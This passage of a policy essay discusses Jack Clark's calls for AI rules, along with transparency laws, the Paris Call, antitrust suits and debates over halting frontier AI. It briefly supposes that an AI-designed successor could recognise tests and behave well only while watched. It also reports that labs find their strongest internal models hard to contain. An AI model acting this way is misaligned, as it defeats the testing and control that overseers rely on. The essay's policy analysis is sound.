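Regulators already approve drugs without requiring an explanation of how they work, as long as trials show that they are effective and safe enough. American doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since 1970, and researchers still debate how it stabilizes mood. If regulators had required an explanation first, patients would have gone without an effective treatment for more than half a century.

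Trials can replace understanding because they reveal failures in a small group before everyone is affected. The same approach would work for many AI-designed instruments. Scientists could test a new microscope on samples they have already examined with an old one, though they would learn less about how it behaves on new kinds of samples.

Testing is a poor replacement for understanding when the first failure could be a disaster, or when the thing being tested might behave differently outside the test. A virus that spreads between people poses the first problem. An AI system that has redesigned its successor could pose both, because the successor might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Clark called the choice "subtle" and offered no rule for making it. A reasonable rule would require more understanding when mistakes are harder to recover from. People could then use a machine's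 unreadable proof about prime numbers, but not its unreadable changes to itself.

### Building and slowing down

After spending several minutes asking governments to build for an enormous acceleration, Clark ended the lecture by asking for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies that build it. He said the world would need to develop the technology "slowly and deliberately".

The two requests can be compatible. In *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (The Interview, 2026), a podcast interview from June, Clark compared the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said he wanted to build the brake so that the world could choose to use it. People might decide, for example, to pause AI research while taking all the benefits they could in biology and medicine. Existing models can already design experiments and find errors in physicists' calculations. With more laboratories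 and trial sites, scientists could get much more out of these models even if companies never trained a better one.

In practice the pedals partly overlap, because a data center that runs a model for cancer researchers in the morning can train a more powerful model in the afternoon. A country that builds one for medicine therefore also adds to the capacity for AI research. Laboratories and power lines create less conflict.

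Clark's economic argument conflicts with restraint more directly. By Anthropic's own account, his $44 trillion probably depends on recursively self-improving AI, which he wants to approach with extreme care. Governments could reasonably want the economic gains or the caution, but Clark did not tell them that choosing one might mean giving up the other.

The transparency law Clark proposed to Bhatt would require companies to disclose how they keep others from stealing their models, how they stop the models from breaking out and causing damage elsewhere, and how they test for safety. Clark argued that regulators would not need special expertise to require these disclosures, and that the AI security institutes several countries have set up could help design common tests. Over time, regulators could trace accidents to particular company practices and write narrower rules against those practices.

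Airlines became much safer in roughly this way, by investigating each crash and changing the rules. The method depends on accidents being small enough to survive and similar enough to learn from. Korn heard Clark say that AI accidents were likely but would teach people to adapt. He agreed that accidents were likely, but he wrote in the post that Post Today reproduced that it might be too late by the time people learned from them. His doubt is strongest for an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control, where the first accident could also be the worst. Clark's method could work for stolen models and break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

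Clark's call for restraint is harder to accept because he works for Anthropic. In March, the host of The Ringer's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway* (2026) asked him what right a private business has to build AI for profit if its leaders think it might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. The question has more force because METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before.

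The usual defense of continuing to develop AI is that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would take its place. That may be true, but every company can say it about the others, and if they all believe it, nobody slows down. The argument justifies continuing only for a company that also works hard for rules that would bind everyone. Clark's request to the IMF is closer to that kind of work than anything a company could do alone, though a lecture requires much less sacrifice from Anthropic than delaying a model would.

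### Events since the lecture

The first international response, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, was modest. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026).

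The United States and China, which have received about 82 percent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022, did not sign. Google and Meta did not sign either. Other American companies did, so the agreement still covers some of the most advanced models, and shared alerts would supply part of the information Clark wants to learn from. But companies can interpret "where appropriate" as they like, so the agreement falls some way short of "unusual and serious rules".

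On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI's risks (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year," November 2026). A year is very fast for a treaty, but under Clark's forecasts full recursive self-improvement could arrive before the framework does.

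The next day, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, both companies have found it hard to contain or control these models, which are far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

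Some employees have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but as Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company would probably use such a model for AI research, where Clark fears a loss of control, and rules that apply only to released products would not cover it. His proposed disclosure law would need to cover unreleased models to be of much use.

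#### The antitrust dispute

Competition law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or get worse products. On September 18, a month before the lecture, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown" (September 2026).

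Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could legally discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for "AI & Antitrust" (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies could use safety as a pretext to keep prices high under a broad exemption.

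A law requiring every developer to meet the same safety standard would avoid much of the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This is one of the better reasons for Clark to take his request to governments as well as his competitors.

### A halt, or no new rules

Some critics think Clark asked for far too little. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (November 2026) reports that the suit uses California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

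In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so no amount of transparency would make it acceptable to keep working toward it. They want an international treaty to stop that work, and suggest that nobody should own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Clark's advice to build more data centers in more countries would make such a treaty harder to enforce. The concentration he complains about would help enforcement, since inspectors would have to watch only one leading chip factory owner and a handful of large buyers.

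Others think that rules would do more harm than good. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI would eventually prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to roughly 600,000 more deaths. With a world population of about 8 billion, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent 10 percent of deaths, the reduction would have to be more than about 1 in 1,300.

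People who think AI has even a small chance of killing everyone will therefore accept a long delay if it makes AI safer. The disagreement is over whether it would. A one-year delay could reduce the risk by much more than 1 in 1,300 if researchers learn to control their models in that time, but it could increase the risk if careful companies wait while reckless ones catch up. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible will consider only the 600,000 deaths.

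Rules can do harm even if they do not delay anything. At the workshop that Barhoumi and colleagues describe, participants discussed audits, disclosure, licenses and legal liability for frontier models. They warned that badly designed rules could slow adoption and strengthen the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. Anthropic is one of those companies, so its competitors have reason to read Clark's proposals closely. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, applies its strictest disclosure duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.
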